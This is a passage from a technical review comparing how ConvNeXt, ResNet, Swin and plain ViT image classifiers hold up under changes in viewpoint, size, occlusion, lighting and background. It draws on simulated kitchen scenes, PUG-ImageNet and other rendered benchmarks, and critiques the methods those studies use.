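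Networks with the same type of backbone can differ as much as the two families do. Yin and colleagues also tested open-vocabulary networks, which can label any category a user names and are trained on far more data. One of them, CAT-Seg, has a Swin-B backbone like MaskFormer's but also uses CLIP. It keeps 0.94 of its score on Pascal-EA, whereas MaskFormer keeps 0.88. The convolutional networks and the conventional transformers differ by about 0.05 on average.

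Changing only the training can also produce a difference of this size. When Yin and colleagues added four standard kinds of augmentation to Mask2Former, one at a time, its score on reconstructed images rose from 87.5 to between 89.6 and 91.6. Its appearance mR fell from 0.89 to between 0.82 and 0.84, about the level of the convolutional networks. The higher starting score explains part of this fall, but the score after material edits also dropped, from 61.5 to between 48.5 and 56.8.

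There is good evidence that the transformers tested handle new materials and styles better than the convolutional networks tested, but little evidence that attention is the reason. A segmentation network with a ConvNeXt backbone would be a much better test of whether attention matters, but neither benchmark includes one.

### No clear winner when objects shrink or move

The transformers' advantage largely disappears under the geometry edits. On Pascal-EA, the convolutional networks keep 0.95 to 0.97 of their score and the transformers keep 0.94 to 0.98. On COCO-EA, the convolutional networks keep 0.89 to 0.94 and the transformers keep 0.90 to 0.92. The open-vocabulary networks do no better despite their extra training data, keeping 0.95 to 0.99 on Pascal-EA and 0.90 to 0.92 on COCO-EA.

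These edits may be too mild to reveal a difference, since nearly every network keeps at least 90% of its score. Yin and colleagues therefore shrank the objects much further for five of the networks. On Pascal-EA, DeepLabV3+ kept 30% of its score, Segmenter 34% and Mask2Former 36%. On COCO-EA the order reversed, with DeepLabV3+ keeping 62%, Segmenter 57% and Mask2Former 56%. DeepLabV3+, which has a ResNet-50 backbone, was the only convolutional network in this harder test. On ImageNet-E, ResNet-50 lost more than twice as many points as ConvNeXt-B when objects shrank to 5% of the image, so a newer convolutional backbone might well have done better in the harder test too.

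## Simulated scenes that compare ConvNeXt with Swin

A simulator holds a three-dimensional model of every object, so it can redraw an object from any side while the rest of the scene stays the same. Editing software can shrink or move an object in a photograph, but it can't show the back of a microwave photographed from the front. In 2022, Ruiz and colleagues used a simulator to compare five ConvNeXt networks with five Swins. Theirs is still the most direct comparison of the two families under attribute changes, because each ConvNeXt is closely matched to a Swin.

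### One kitchen, 92 objects and five kinds of change

The dataset, called the Naturalistic Variation Object Dataset (NVD), contains 272,000 images of the same kitchen with one main object on a table. Ruiz and colleagues started with ImageNet classes that suit a kitchen and have object models in the simulator, ThreeDWorld. They dropped iPods and paintbrushes, which all the networks recognised very poorly, and removed seven models of low quality or inconsistent size. That left 92 models in 17 classes. The classes vary in size, with 15 pillows and 10 computer mice but only one microwave and one cowboy hat.

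Each object appears under 27 lightings, from dim to overexposed. *ThreeDWorld* (2020) explains that a single main light in the simulator acts as the sun and casts the shadows. The rest of the light comes from a photograph of a real place, wrapped around the scene. This photograph records more information about light than an ordinary image does.

Ruiz and colleagues then varied one thing at a time:

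| Change | Range | Step | Reference condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object rotation around its vertical axis | Full circle | 15° | Usual pose |
| Camera orbit around the object | Full circle | 30° | Front view |
| Camera elevation | 0° (level) to 90° (overhead) | 5° | 45° |
| Object scale | 1 to 0.2 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Occlusion | Another object crosses the frame from left to right | Varies | No occluder |

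With 92 objects and 27 lightings, each setting requires 2,484 images. The first four changes therefore account for about 179,000 images, and occlusion accounts for most of the rest. At a scale of 0.2, an object covers about 4% of its original area. The occluders are a stone bookend, a red die and a green L-shaped block, none of which belongs to an ImageNet-1k class.

### Counting the answers that survive a change

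Ruiz and colleagues call their method counterfactual simulation testing. They treat each image as the output of a function:

x = g(θ, ψ, κ)

Here θ is the one property under study, such as camera elevation. ψ stands for the choice of object, lighting and occluder, and κ for everything that never varies, such as the furniture. The simulator renders a scene at an easy reference value θ₀ and again at another value θ, with ψ and κ unchanged. If a network recognised the object in the first image, testing it on the second answers a counterfactual question, such as whether it would still have been right if the camera had been overhead.

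The PCCP, the third measure introduced earlier, is the share of correct answers that remain correct. Calculating it for every value of θ gives a curve, and a flatter curve means a more robust network.

Suppose two networks classify 100 scenes with a cup. At the reference elevation of 45°, the first network recognises 90 cups and the second 70. From overhead, the first recognises 54 of its 90 and the second 49 of its 70. The first network is right more often from overhead, but it started with 20 more correct answers, perhaps only because it classifies rendered images better. Its PCCP is 54/90 = 0.60 and the second network's is 49/70 = 0.70, so by this measure the second network is less sensitive to the change of viewpoint.

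Ruiz and colleagues count the top five guesses because the kitchen contains other objects with ImageNet labels, especially the dining table. A network may recognise both the cup and the table but rank the table first.

### Accuracy on the rendered images

The table gives accuracy averaged over the whole dataset, including both easy and hard conditions. Each cell lists the ConvNeXt first and the Swin second.

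| Pair | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | NVD, first guess (%) | NVD, top five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 28 / 28 | 82.1 / 81.2 | 24.7 / 21.1 | 46.7 / 41.1 |
| Small | 50 / 50 | 83.1 / 83.2 | 27.7 / 22.1 | 50.0 / 42.9 |
| Base | 89 / 88 | 83.8 / 83.5 | 23.5 / 22.7 | 50.2 / 45.2 |
| Base-22k | 89 / 88 | 85.8 / 85.2 | 34.0 / 31.5 | 58.9 / 56.6 |
| Large-22k | 198 / 197 | 86.6 / 86.3 | 43.1 / 36.3 | 67.6 / 61.4 |

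ConvNeXt is more accurate in every pair, even the Small one, where Swin has slightly higher ImageNet accuracy. Earlier studies, which used older convolutional networks, had found that transformers generalise better to unfamiliar kinds of image. Ruiz and colleagues attribute the different result to ConvNeXt's modernised design. These averages combine the design's effect on rendered images in general with its effect on unusual views and sizes, so the PCCP curves are needed to separate the two.

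Extra training data makes a larger difference than the choice of family. The "22k" Base models have the same architectures as the other Base models but were pretrained on ImageNet-22k. This pretraining raises top-five accuracy by 8.7 points for ConvNeXt and 11.4 for Swin, while ConvNeXt's lead over Swin ranges from 2.3 to 7.1 points. Going from Tiny to Base without extra data adds only 3.5 and 4.1 points, respectively. The PCCP curves also improve, on average, with model size and extra training data in both families.

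### ConvNeXt is usually ahead when the viewpoint changes

All ten networks lose many correct answers when the camera moves from 45° to a level or overhead view. From overhead, every ConvNeXt keeps more of them than its paired Swin, and the best network, the Large ConvNeXt, keeps about 73%. Results are more mixed at other elevations. The Small ConvNeXt does very badly at low elevations, and both Base ConvNeXts do slightly worse than their Swins over some ranges of angles.

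ConvNeXt also leads at all sizes when the camera circles the object, except for the Base-22k pair between 150° and 180°, where Swin is slightly ahead. Both families do worst when the camera is behind the object. The back of a microwave is an uncommon view, and some lighting conditions overexpose the scene from that side.

When the object turns and the camera stays still, ConvNeXt is again ahead on average, but by less. ImageNet-E tested a different kind of rotation, in which software turned a flat cutout, so the object tipped over but still showed the same side. Swin did as well as ConvNeXt or better on that test.

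ConvNeXt's lead could still come from how the networks handle rendered images rather than changes in viewpoint. To check this, Ruiz and colleagues trained all the networks for 30 more epochs on the simulated objects, in their usual pose and under one bright lighting, then repeated the object-rotation test. ConvNeXt remained ahead overall, although the performance of some smaller ConvNeXts fell sharply when the object faced directly away. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that these networks had overfitted to the usual pose. The overall result makes unfamiliarity with rendered objects a less likely explanation for ConvNeXt's lead on object rotation, but the check didn't cover the other four changes.

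### The evidence about lighting is indirect

Ruiz and colleagues also suggest, based on the two rotation tests, that ConvNeXt handles changes in lighting better than Swin. Many of the lighting setups include a window behind the object. When the camera circles the object, both the visible side of the object and the direction of the light relative to the camera change. When only the object turns, the lights stay fixed relative to the camera. ConvNeXt's lead is larger when the camera moves, and they attribute the extra lead to lighting.

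The tests differ in background as well as lighting, though, because the orbiting camera captures a different part of the kitchen behind the object. A network that handles new backgrounds better would therefore show the same pattern. ConvNeXt did lose less accuracy than Swin when ImageNet-E changed the background.

The claim is only a plausible guess, but the dataset could support a much better test because it shows every object in the same pose under all 27 lightings. Using one lighting as the reference condition and computing the PCCP for the others would isolate the effect of lighting.

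### Small objects favour ConvNeXt in three of the five pairs

At full size, the Large ConvNeXt's top five predictions include the correct label for 93.8% of images, compared with 90.5% for the Large Swin. As the objects shrink, ConvNeXt retains far more correct answers than Swin in the Small, Base-22k and Large-22k pairs. In the two pairs with extra training data, the gap becomes large below a scale of 0.6.

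In the Tiny and Base pairs, ConvNeXt and Swin perform very similarly, with Swin slightly ahead on the smallest objects. The gap in the Small pair doesn't look like an effect of model size, since Small lies between Tiny and Base. The pattern also differs from results on ImageNet-E's photographs, where ConvNeXt lost less accuracy than Swin on shrunken objects at all three sizes.

Chance differences between individual trained networks may partly explain these results. Ruiz and colleagues also tested Swin V2, a revised Swin with the same number of parameters. Its Small version was much more robust than the original Swin-S to every change except occlusion, a bigger improvement than at other sizes. So the original Swin-S may be a weak network for its size, which would exaggerate ConvNeXt's lead in the Small pair. Swin V2 also matched ConvNeXt on object scale in some comparisons. But it takes images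 of at least 256×256 pixels instead of 224×224, which gives it about 31% more pixels for a small object, so it isn't a fair match for ConvNeXt either.

### Swin keeps more answers under heavy occlusion

Both families lose correct answers quickly as the occluder moves in front of the main object. When the occluder is directly in front, every Swin model keeps more of its correct answers than the matching ConvNeXt. Swin is slightly ahead at many other positions, though Ruiz and colleagues also describe the two families as roughly equivalent until the occlusion becomes severe. They found a similar result when they removed patches from real photographs.

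They also calculated the share of all answers, right or wrong, that stay the same. Swin's advantage on this measure is larger. Some of ConvNeXt's wrong answers became right when the die, bookend or block came into view, even though it hid part of the main object. ConvNeXt's answers therefore seem to depend more on nearby objects than Swin's do, which sometimes helps ConvNeXt.

Ruiz and colleagues report that Swin V2 responds to occlusion almost exactly as the original Swin does, but also that it is less robust to occlusion than ConvNeXt. Together, these statements are hard to reconcile with the main finding that Swin is more robust than ConvNeXt. One of them may be a mistake, or they may refer to different positions of the occluder.

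### Problems with the design

PCCP scores each network on its own set of initially correct answers. In the cup example, suppose the first network's 90 cups include all 70 of the second's, and both networks still recognise 49 of those 70 from overhead. Then they are equally robust on the cups they both recognised initially. The first network scores lower only because it also initially recognised 20 harder cups and still recognises just 5 of them from overhead.

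This probably works against ConvNeXt, which initially recognises more of the rendered objects. Its lead on viewpoint and small objects may be larger than it appears in the curves, and some of Swin's lead on occlusion may come from the choice of measure. Scoring both networks only on scenes whose objects both recognised at first would show whether this is so, and Ruiz and colleagues have released the images needed for this test.

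Using the top five guesses reduces the problem with the dining table but makes the test less sensitive. If "cup" falls from first place to fifth, the network's answer still counts as conserved. Ruiz and colleagues also plotted the curves for first guesses alone, but they consider them too noisy to draw conclusions from. The accuracy figures partly support this view, since the Base ConvNeXt has the lowest first-guess accuracy of the five ConvNeXts but a higher top-five accuracy than Tiny or Small. Limiting the possible answers to the 17 classes in the dataset would also have excluded the dining table.

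The comparison also uses only one trained network per model. The error bars come from resampling the results 100 times, so they don't include variation between training runs. ImageNet accuracy varies little between runs, but accuracy on unusual views may well vary more. One reason to suspect this is the odd pattern across sizes, with ConvNeXt far ahead on small objects in some pairs and level in others.

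The images also have limited variety. The 2,484 images for each setting show only 92 objects, all in one kitchen, and 42 of those objects come from four classes (pillows, mice, dumbbells and hammers). Each object appears under 27 lightings, so an object with a strange shape presents the same difficulty 27 times. A different set of objects could plausibly change the smaller differences, though probably not the consistent result from overhead.

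The study provides little evidence about plain ViTs, because Swin's early layers restrict attention to small windows. In a plain ViT, attention can connect distant parts of an image in the first layer, which is why many researchers expected transformers to handle occlusion well.

### Later tests of occlusion disagree

No independent group appears to have repeated the full comparison. The main reuse of the dataset is in *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (Lee, Bargal and colleagues, 2023), which uses only the occlusion images and adds two new tests. Four of the paper's six researchers also worked on the original study.

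The first new test repeats the simulated set-up with real objects. Lee and colleagues photographed more than 40 objects on a table, one at a time, first without an occluder and then with a painted block or piece of cardboard at 12 positions in front of each object. The objects belong to 16 of the 17 classes in the simulated dataset. The second test pastes cutouts, such as skateboards or popcorn, onto ImageNet's validation photographs until they cover about 10, 20 or 30% of the image. It usually uses several copies of the same cutout.

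The table gives accuracy under occlusion. It uses the top five guesses for the first two tests and the first guess for the third.

| Test by Lee and colleagues | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-S | Swin-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated occluders (%) | 25.4 | 18.4 | 21.9 | 20.5 |
| Real blocks and cardboard (%) | 40.4 | 41.9 | 48.4 | 44.3 |
| Pasted cutouts (%) | 47.6 | 56.5 | 49.4 | 60.4 |

On the simulated images, ConvNeXt is more accurate than Swin at both sizes, although Swin conserves more of its correct answers under the heaviest occlusion. Both can be true because ConvNeXt probably recognises more objects before the occluder is added, and it gains some correct answers afterwards, which count towards accuracy but not PCCP. ConvNeXt is therefore the better choice for someone who wants the fewest mistakes on these images.

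Neither family is clearly better on the photographs of real occluders. There are only about 500 of these photographs, so the 1.5-point difference between the Tiny networks could easily be due to chance. Swin has a clear advantage on the pasted cutouts. Accuracy drops by 34.5 points for ConvNeXt-T and 24.7 for Swin-T compared with the ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the Small networks differ by a similar amount.

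Lee and colleagues also retrained the four networks with Patch Mixing, which replaces some patches of a training image with patches from another image. ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points. But ConvNeXt-S's accuracy on the simulated occluders rose from 21.9% to 25.8%, and Swin-S's accuracy on the real ones rose from 44.3% to 48.2%, almost level with ConvNeXt-S. Retraining can therefore change these scores about as much as switching architecture family does, so results from single networks are less convincing.

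Jesslen and colleagues got the opposite result with pasted occluders in *NOVUM* (2023). They fine-tuned several networks to recognise 12 kinds of object and then covered part of each object. All the networks scored 99.3 or 99.4% on the uncovered objects, so the problem of different starting sets hardly arises. With 60 to 80% of the object covered, ConvNeXt scored 50.9%, a plain ViT-B 49.4%, Swin-T 46.2% and ResNet-50 45.2%. ConvNeXt also beat Swin-T under lighter occlusion. But *NOVUM* lists 28 million parameters for Swin-T and gives no count for ConvNeXt, so the two may differ in size.

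The disagreement may arise because Swin's advantage depends on how the occluders are spread out. Several cutouts scattered over a photograph leave many small visible pieces, whereas one block hides a single region. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) partly fits this explanation. Its transformer and convolutional CLIP models were about equally accurate on uncovered vehicles, but the transformers did substantially better when the occlusion was dispersed. However, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *A deeper look into occlusion types and their impact on object recognition models*, covered about a quarter of each object with horizontal lines, which is also a dispersed pattern, and found that ConvNeXt was about as robust as the transformers, while ResNet did far worse. The transformers' advantage over ResNet is therefore easier to reproduce than an advantage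 over modern convolutional networks.

The largest test with natural occlusion includes plain ViTs but not ConvNeXt. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?*, cut 88,000 images of objects out of video frames and sorted them by how much of the object was hidden. They fine-tuned each network on unoccluded objects only. The next table gives accuracy on a subset of 552 images that they also showed to people. DeiT-B, like ViT-B, is a plain ViT.

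| | Nothing hidden (%) | Up to half hidden (%) | More than half hidden (%) | Total drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 69.6 | 58.7 | 17.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 (convolutional) | 79.9 | 69.0 | 62.0 | 17.9 |
| ViT-B | 67.4 | 66.3 | 61.4 | 6.0 |
| DeiT-B | 84.2 | 78.3 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| Swin-B | 91.8 | 82.6 | 74.4 | 17.4 |
| People | 94.7 | 86.2 | 80.0 | 14.7 |

Swin-B is the most accurate network at every level of occlusion, but it loses the same number of points as ResNet-50. On the full set of images, Kassaw and colleagues found that all the networks declined at about the same rate, so a network's accuracy on unoccluded objects predicted its rank on occluded ones well. The two plain ViTs have the smallest drops in the table, which would fit the idea that early global attention helps. But ViT-B starts with much lower accuracy than the others, and each level has only 184 images,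 which show different objects from those at other levels rather than the same objects with more hidden. DeiT-B's smaller drop is more interesting because it starts with higher accuracy than ResNet-50, although it is also a much larger network.

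## Other tests on rendered objects

Ruiz and colleagues compared ConvNeXt only with Swin, and only in one kitchen. The studies below rendered more kinds of object against more backgrounds and also tested plain ViTs. Their rankings of the networks are less stable. How a network was trained often matters more than whether it uses convolution or attention, and some results reverse when researchers adapt or score the same kinds of network differently.

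### PUG-ImageNet

*PUG* (Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues, 2023) introduced several datasets made with Unreal Engine, software that game studios use to draw realistic scenes. One of them, PUG-ImageNet, tests networks trained on ImageNet. It has 88,328 images of 724 three-dimensional models from 151 ImageNet classes, while the kitchen dataset has 92 models from 17 classes. The images vary one property at a time, across 64 backgrounds, 7 sizes, 9 textures, 7 light intensities, 18 camera orientations and 18 object orientations.

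The next table gives accuracy on the images for each property. Bordes and colleagues report ten factors because they split camera and object orientation into yaw (turning around the vertical axis), pitch (tipping forwards or backwards) and roll (tipping sideways). The table averages these three directions.

| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B | ViT-L | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
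| ImageNet photographs | 81.5 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 85.8 | 83.6 |
| Camera orientation | 32.7 | 36.2 | 34.5 | 43.2 | 47.8 |
| Object orientation | 28.2 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 37.1 | 42.1 |
| Size | 35.7 | 39.7 | 33.0 | 46.4 | 52.9 |
| Texture | 27.0 | 31.1 | 28.5 | 42.9 | 40.1 |
| Light | 13.6 | 14.1 | 4.1 | 8.9 | 19.1 |
| Background | 29.5 | 32.8 | 26.6 | 34.6 | 42.0 |
| Average of the ten factors | 28.8 | 32.4 | 27.6 | 37.4 | 42.4 |

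On the rendered images of PUG-ImageNet, ViT-B scores about the same as ResNet-50 on average, although it is nearly 3 points better on ImageNet. Swin-B is slightly worse than ViT-B on ImageNet but almost 15 points better on PUG-ImageNet. Bordes and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between accuracy on the two datasets.

These scores don't directly measure sensitivity, because there is no easy reference condition to compare them with. A network can score well because it copes with changes or because it recognises rendered objects well in general. The second explanation looks more likely for Swin-B's lead over ResNet-50, because Swin-B's accuracy is about 1.4 to 1.6 times ResNet-50's on all ten factors. If Swin-B were especially good with unusual poses, for example, its lead should be proportionally larger there than on backgrounds.

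ViT-L's results are less even. Its accuracy is 1.6 times ResNet-50's when texture changes, but only about two-thirds of it when the light changes. Attention probably doesn't explain the poor result on light, since Swin-B, which also uses attention, has the best score. BiT, a large convolutional network trained on 300 million images, scores only 6.3%.

### ConvNeXt against plain ViTs

The first results on PUG-ImageNet didn't include ConvNeXt, but Vishniakov and colleagues later tested it against plain ViTs. They did no further training, so that the results would be useful to people who rely on ready-made models. For the supervised pair, they chose ConvNeXt-B and DeiT 3, a ViT-B with an improved training recipe.

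The CLIP pair came from OpenCLIP, a public collection of CLIP models. Other ViTs in the collection were trained on larger datasets and performed better, but it had few ConvNeXts, and most of those had no ViT counterpart with similar accuracy, size and training data. Vishniakov and colleagues therefore chose a pair trained on 400 million captioned images. They left out self-supervised networks, which had behaved much like supervised ones in preliminary tests, possibly because both kinds finish with supervised training on ImageNet.

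ConvNeXt was more accurate than ViT on almost all ten factors of PUG-ImageNet, with both supervised and CLIP training. Vishniakov and colleagues also tested other sizes and report the average for each network:

| Size | Training | ImageNet accuracy, ConvNeXt / ViT (%) | PUG-ImageNet accuracy, ConvNeXt / ViT (%) | ConvNeXt's lead on PUG-ImageNet (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Supervised | 84.6 / 83.1 | 29.4 / 24.7 | 4.7 |
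| Base | Supervised | 85.5 / 85.5 | 32.2 / 29.4 | 2.8 |
| Large | Supervised | 86.6 / 87.0 | 34.6 / 34.3 | 0.3 |
| Huge | Supervised | 87.0 / 87.2 | 35.6 / 36.9 | −1.3 |
| Base | CLIP | 66.3 / 67.0 | 27.0 / 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Large | CLIP | 75.2 / 74.8 | 35.4 / 32.9 | 2.5 |
| Huge | CLIP | 78.6 / 77.3 | 43.2 / 38.8 | 4.4 |

ConvNeXt does better than ViT in six of the seven comparisons. With supervised training, its lead seems to disappear as the networks grow, but the size labels are misleading because the small ConvNeXt needs nearly twice as much computation as the small ViT, while the huge ViT needs almost three times as much as the huge ConvNeXt.

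The results are more consistent when the supervised networks are paired by computation. ConvNeXt-Tiny and the small ViT both use about 4.5 billion operations per image and differ by only 0.2 points on ImageNet. On PUG-ImageNet, ConvNeXt-Tiny scores 27.0% and the small ViT 24.7%. The huge ConvNeXt and the large ViT both use about 61 billion operations and score 87.0% on ImageNet. On PUG-ImageNet, the ConvNeXt scores 35.6% and the ViT 34.3%. Across these two pairs and the base pair, ConvNeXt leads by 1.3 to 2.8 points. This advantage is fairly consistent but small, and all three comparisons use the same 724 objects.

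The CLIP results show the opposite trend: the lead grows with model size. But the base pair learned from 400 million captioned images and the larger pairs from 2 billion, so the difference in training data could explain the trend. ConvNeXt also has slightly higher ImageNet accuracy at the two larger sizes.

Vishniakov and colleagues conclude that ConvNeXt is better "on synthetic data", a narrower claim than that it is less sensitive to attribute changes. Their other tests support this caution, since ConvNeXt and ViT did about equally well when averaged across seven variants of ImageNet, including new photographs, digitally corrupted ones and sketches. Ruiz and colleagues trained their networks on some of the simulated objects to try to rule out unfamiliarity with rendered images as an explanation. Vishniakov and colleagues did no similar check, so ConvNeXt's lead over plain ViTs could come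 entirely from how it handles rendered images.

Convolution also isn't necessary to beat a plain ViT on this dataset. Swin-B led ViT-B by almost 15 points in the earlier table, several times ConvNeXt-B's lead over DeiT 3. Swin-B's score can't safely be compared directly with ConvNeXt-B's, since the two research groups may have cropped and resized the images differently. But the staged design that ConvNeXt and Swin share explains ConvNeXt-B's lead at least as plausibly as convolution does.

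### Linear probing favours ResNet-50 and fine-tuning favours ViT

Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, made a much larger dataset and did measure accuracy drops. They took 50 objects in each of 54 categories from an online library of 3D models and placed them on photographic backgrounds. They varied pose, position, size, lighting colour and background, separately and together, to produce about 7 million images.

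Each property has a usual value, such as an upright pose. Ibrahim and colleagues adapted pretrained networks to the 54 categories using images in which every property had its usual value. They did this both by linear probing, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged, and by fine-tuning, which changes the whole network. They then tested each network on new objects, first with the usual values and then with one property changed.

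They conclude that architecture has only a minor effect on robustness and that more pretraining data helps. The next table gives the accuracy drops for the ResNet-50 and the ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

| Change | Linear probing, ResNet-50 | Linear probing, ViT-B | Fine-tuning, ResNet-50 | Fine-tuning, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 35.49 | 39.87 | 46.68 | 46.95 |
| Background | 23.20 | 20.38 | 29.87 | 9.83 |
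| Size | 14.85 | 26.73 | 19.54 | 18.01 |
| Position | 0.51 | 6.97 | 3.74 | 2.78 |
| Lighting colour | 1.04 | 0.89 | 2.35 | 0.19 |
| Average | 15.02 | 18.97 | 20.44 | 15.55 |

ResNet-50 loses about 4 points less than ViT-B under linear probing but about 5 points more under fine-tuning. A study that used only one of these methods would therefore have found a clear winner, but which model won would have depended on the method.

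Part of the difference between the networks' drops comes from their different accuracy in the usual setting. Under linear probing, ViT-B scored 78.9% in that setting and ResNet-50 scored 76.2%. Subtracting the average drops leaves 59.9% for ViT-B and 61.2% for ResNet-50, so they were almost equally accurate on the changed images. After fine-tuning, the same calculation gives 68.9% for ViT-B and 66.2% for ResNet-50.

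The starting accuracies are also imprecise. In the detailed results, nearly all the accuracies for new objects in the usual setting are multiples of 1/54, which suggests that the test set for that setting had only one image per category. If so, one more correct answer would raise a network's starting accuracy by 1.9 points and increase each of its five drops by the same amount. A difference of 4 or 5 points between two networks would then amount to only two or three answers.

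With both linear probing and fine-tuning, ViT-B does slightly better than ResNet-50 on lighting colour and better by a larger margin on background. When the background changes, it loses 2.8 points less than ResNet-50 with linear probing and 20.0 points less with fine-tuning. Among the versions pretrained on ImageNet-1k, ViT also loses less when the background changes, with drops of 24.4 points against ResNet-50's 27.8 under linear probing and 14.4 against 18.4 under fine-tuning.

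The 20-point gap still looks unusual. After fine-tuning, the ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21k lost 11.5 points more to background changes than the one pretrained on the smaller dataset, even though extra data usually helped. Different groups trained the two ResNet-50s using different recipes, so something other than the amount of data may be responsible. Without background, ViT-B's advantage after fine-tuning shrinks from 4.9 points to 1.1.

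Size and position account for most of ResNet-50's advantage under linear probing. It loses almost nothing when an object moves, as expected of a network that applies the same filters everywhere. But after fine-tuning, it loses slightly more than ViT-B. Perhaps ResNet-50's pretrained features tolerate changes in position well, and fine-tuning on objects in one standard position reduces that tolerance. The ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1k shows a similar but smaller effect: it loses 5.1 points under linear probing and 6.7 after fine-tuning.

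ViT-B is also much larger than ResNet-50, and the study did not include Swin or ConvNeXt, so the results provide little evidence about whether modern networks of equal size would differ.

The training objective could make a bigger difference than the architecture. A masked autoencoder (MAE) is also a plain ViT, but after fine-tuning it lost 30.5 points on average and 44.7 points when the background changed. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that reconstructing missing patches encourages a network to encode the background in detail. Under linear probing, the MAE had the smallest average drop, 7.2 points, but only because its accuracy was just 21.1% to begin with.

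### Unusual poses and new categories

Pose was the hardest change for both families. After fine-tuning, ten of the eleven networks lost between 46 and 54 points, and the other lost 56. ResNet-50 and ViT-B differed by 0.3 points with ImageNet-21k pretraining, and ViT-B did better by 4.0 points with ImageNet-1k. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Abbas and Deny's *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) as evidence that both convolutional networks and ViTs are brittle when pose changes. That study tested many networks but varied only orientation and scale.

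Training on varied images reduces the problem, but the improvement doesn't carry over well to categories shown without that variation. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned the networks again, this time varying one property in half the categories and showing the other half only in the usual setting. Ideally, a network trained on chairs from every side but only upright cups would learn something about rotation that also helps it recognize rotated cups.

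None of the networks did this well. On varied images, their accuracy averaged about 50 points lower for the categories they had seen only in the usual setting. The gap was 45 to 47 points for the supervised ResNet-50s and 50 to 53 for the supervised ViTs. Convolutional networks may therefore have a slight advantage here, but both families seem to learn about variation largely one category at a time.

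### Errors inside the training range

In most of these tests, objects appear in conditions that were rare or absent in training, which could explain the networks' errors. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, ruled out that explanation by using the same fixed ranges of camera and lighting settings for training and testing. They rendered about 500 objects from ShapeNet, a public collection of three-dimensional models, with 1,000 images of each, and drew the settings for every image at random from those ranges.

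The table gives accuracy on new images of the training objects and on images of new objects. The anti-aliased and shift-invariant networks are convolutional networks modified so that small shifts of the image affect the output less. ViT and DeiT are both plain ViTs.

| Accuracy (%) | ResNet | Anti-aliased | Shift-invariant | ViT | DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training objects | 75 | 82 | 80 | 58 | 63 |
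| New objects | 70 | 74 | 72 | 59 | 64 |

The convolutional networks are more accurate, by 12 to 24 points on the training objects and 6 to 15 on new ones. This fits the idea that a plain ViT needs more data because it has fewer built-in assumptions about images. The training set has half a million images, less than half as many as ImageNet-1k, and they show only about 500 different objects. The convolutional networks' lead is smaller on new objects, which suggests that part of it comes from learning the training objects well.

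Madan and colleagues then looked for misclassified images that were similar to correctly classified ones. Their method, CMA-Search, starts with an image that a network classifies correctly and tries small changes to the camera or lighting settings, staying within the training range. It uses the results to choose the next changes and stops when it finds an error. Changes to the camera produced an error for 71% of the starting images, with an average change of only 1.83% in the camera's position. Changes to the lighting produced an error for 42%, with an average change of 6.52%.

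Average accuracy can therefore hide a lot of instability. A test that moves the camera around an object in steps of 30°, as in the kitchen scenes, could easily miss errors that occur between two steps. But because the search looks for the worst case, its success rate doesn't measure how often an ordinary small movement would cause an error.

Madan and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment that is relevant to every comparison of single networks. They trained small classifiers on artificial 20-dimensional data and found one that was fairly robust: a search found errors near only 14% of the inputs it classified correctly. It stayed robust when they retrained it on newly drawn data, but when they retrained it from different random starting weights, the search found errors near 99% of correctly classified inputs. Image classifiers may well vary less.

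### A wide spread among transformers

In a more recent test that includes newer self-supervised transformers, Leinberger (2026) rendered ShapeNet objects in Unreal Engine and varied viewpoint, material, background, lighting colour and fog one at a time. The study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, is a master's thesis with about 160 images for each condition.

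Leinberger compared the networks by nearest neighbours because some of them have no ImageNet classifier. For each rendered image, this method finds the ImageNet images with the most similar features and predicts a label by a vote over their labels, with closer matches counting for more. Leinberger also tested the networks' own classifiers where they had them. The table also includes nearest-neighbour results on PUG-ImageNet.

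| Network | Type | Own classifier (%) | Nearest neighbours (%) | PUG-ImageNet, nearest neighbours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional, supervised | 12.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 |
| ViT-L | Plain ViT, supervised | 15.8 | 15.7 | 30.9 |
| Swin-L | Swin, supervised | 26.4 | 23.2 | 44.5 |
| CLIP-L | Plain ViT, CLIP, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | 33.9 | 34.4 | 53.7 |
| DINOv2-L | Plain ViT, self-supervised | – | 38.6 | 52.7 |

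ViT-L leads ResNet-50 by 6.5 points with nearest-neighbour classification and by 3.7 points with the networks' own classifiers. DINOv2-L leads ViT-L by 22.9 points with nearest neighbours. The gap between two plain ViTs with different training is thus several times the gap between a supervised ViT and an old convolutional network.

Scores for smaller plain ViTs vary just as much. The early self-supervised model DINOv1-B scores 8.7%, a supervised ViT-B scores 13.2%, and DINOv2-B scores 31.7%. Fine-tuning on ImageNet raises a CLIP ViT-B from 8.6% to 25.7%, so the last stage of training can change the score by more than the gap between ResNet-50 and ViT-L.

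Image size may explain some of DINOv2's success. Leinberger gave DINOv2 images of 518×518 pixels and most other networks 224×224, so DINOv2 received more than five times as many pixels. This can't be the whole explanation, because the newer DINOv3-L scored 38.3% with 256×256 images. But the small DINOv3 scored only 15.5%, compared with 24.7% for the small DINOv2, so the effect of image size remains unclear.

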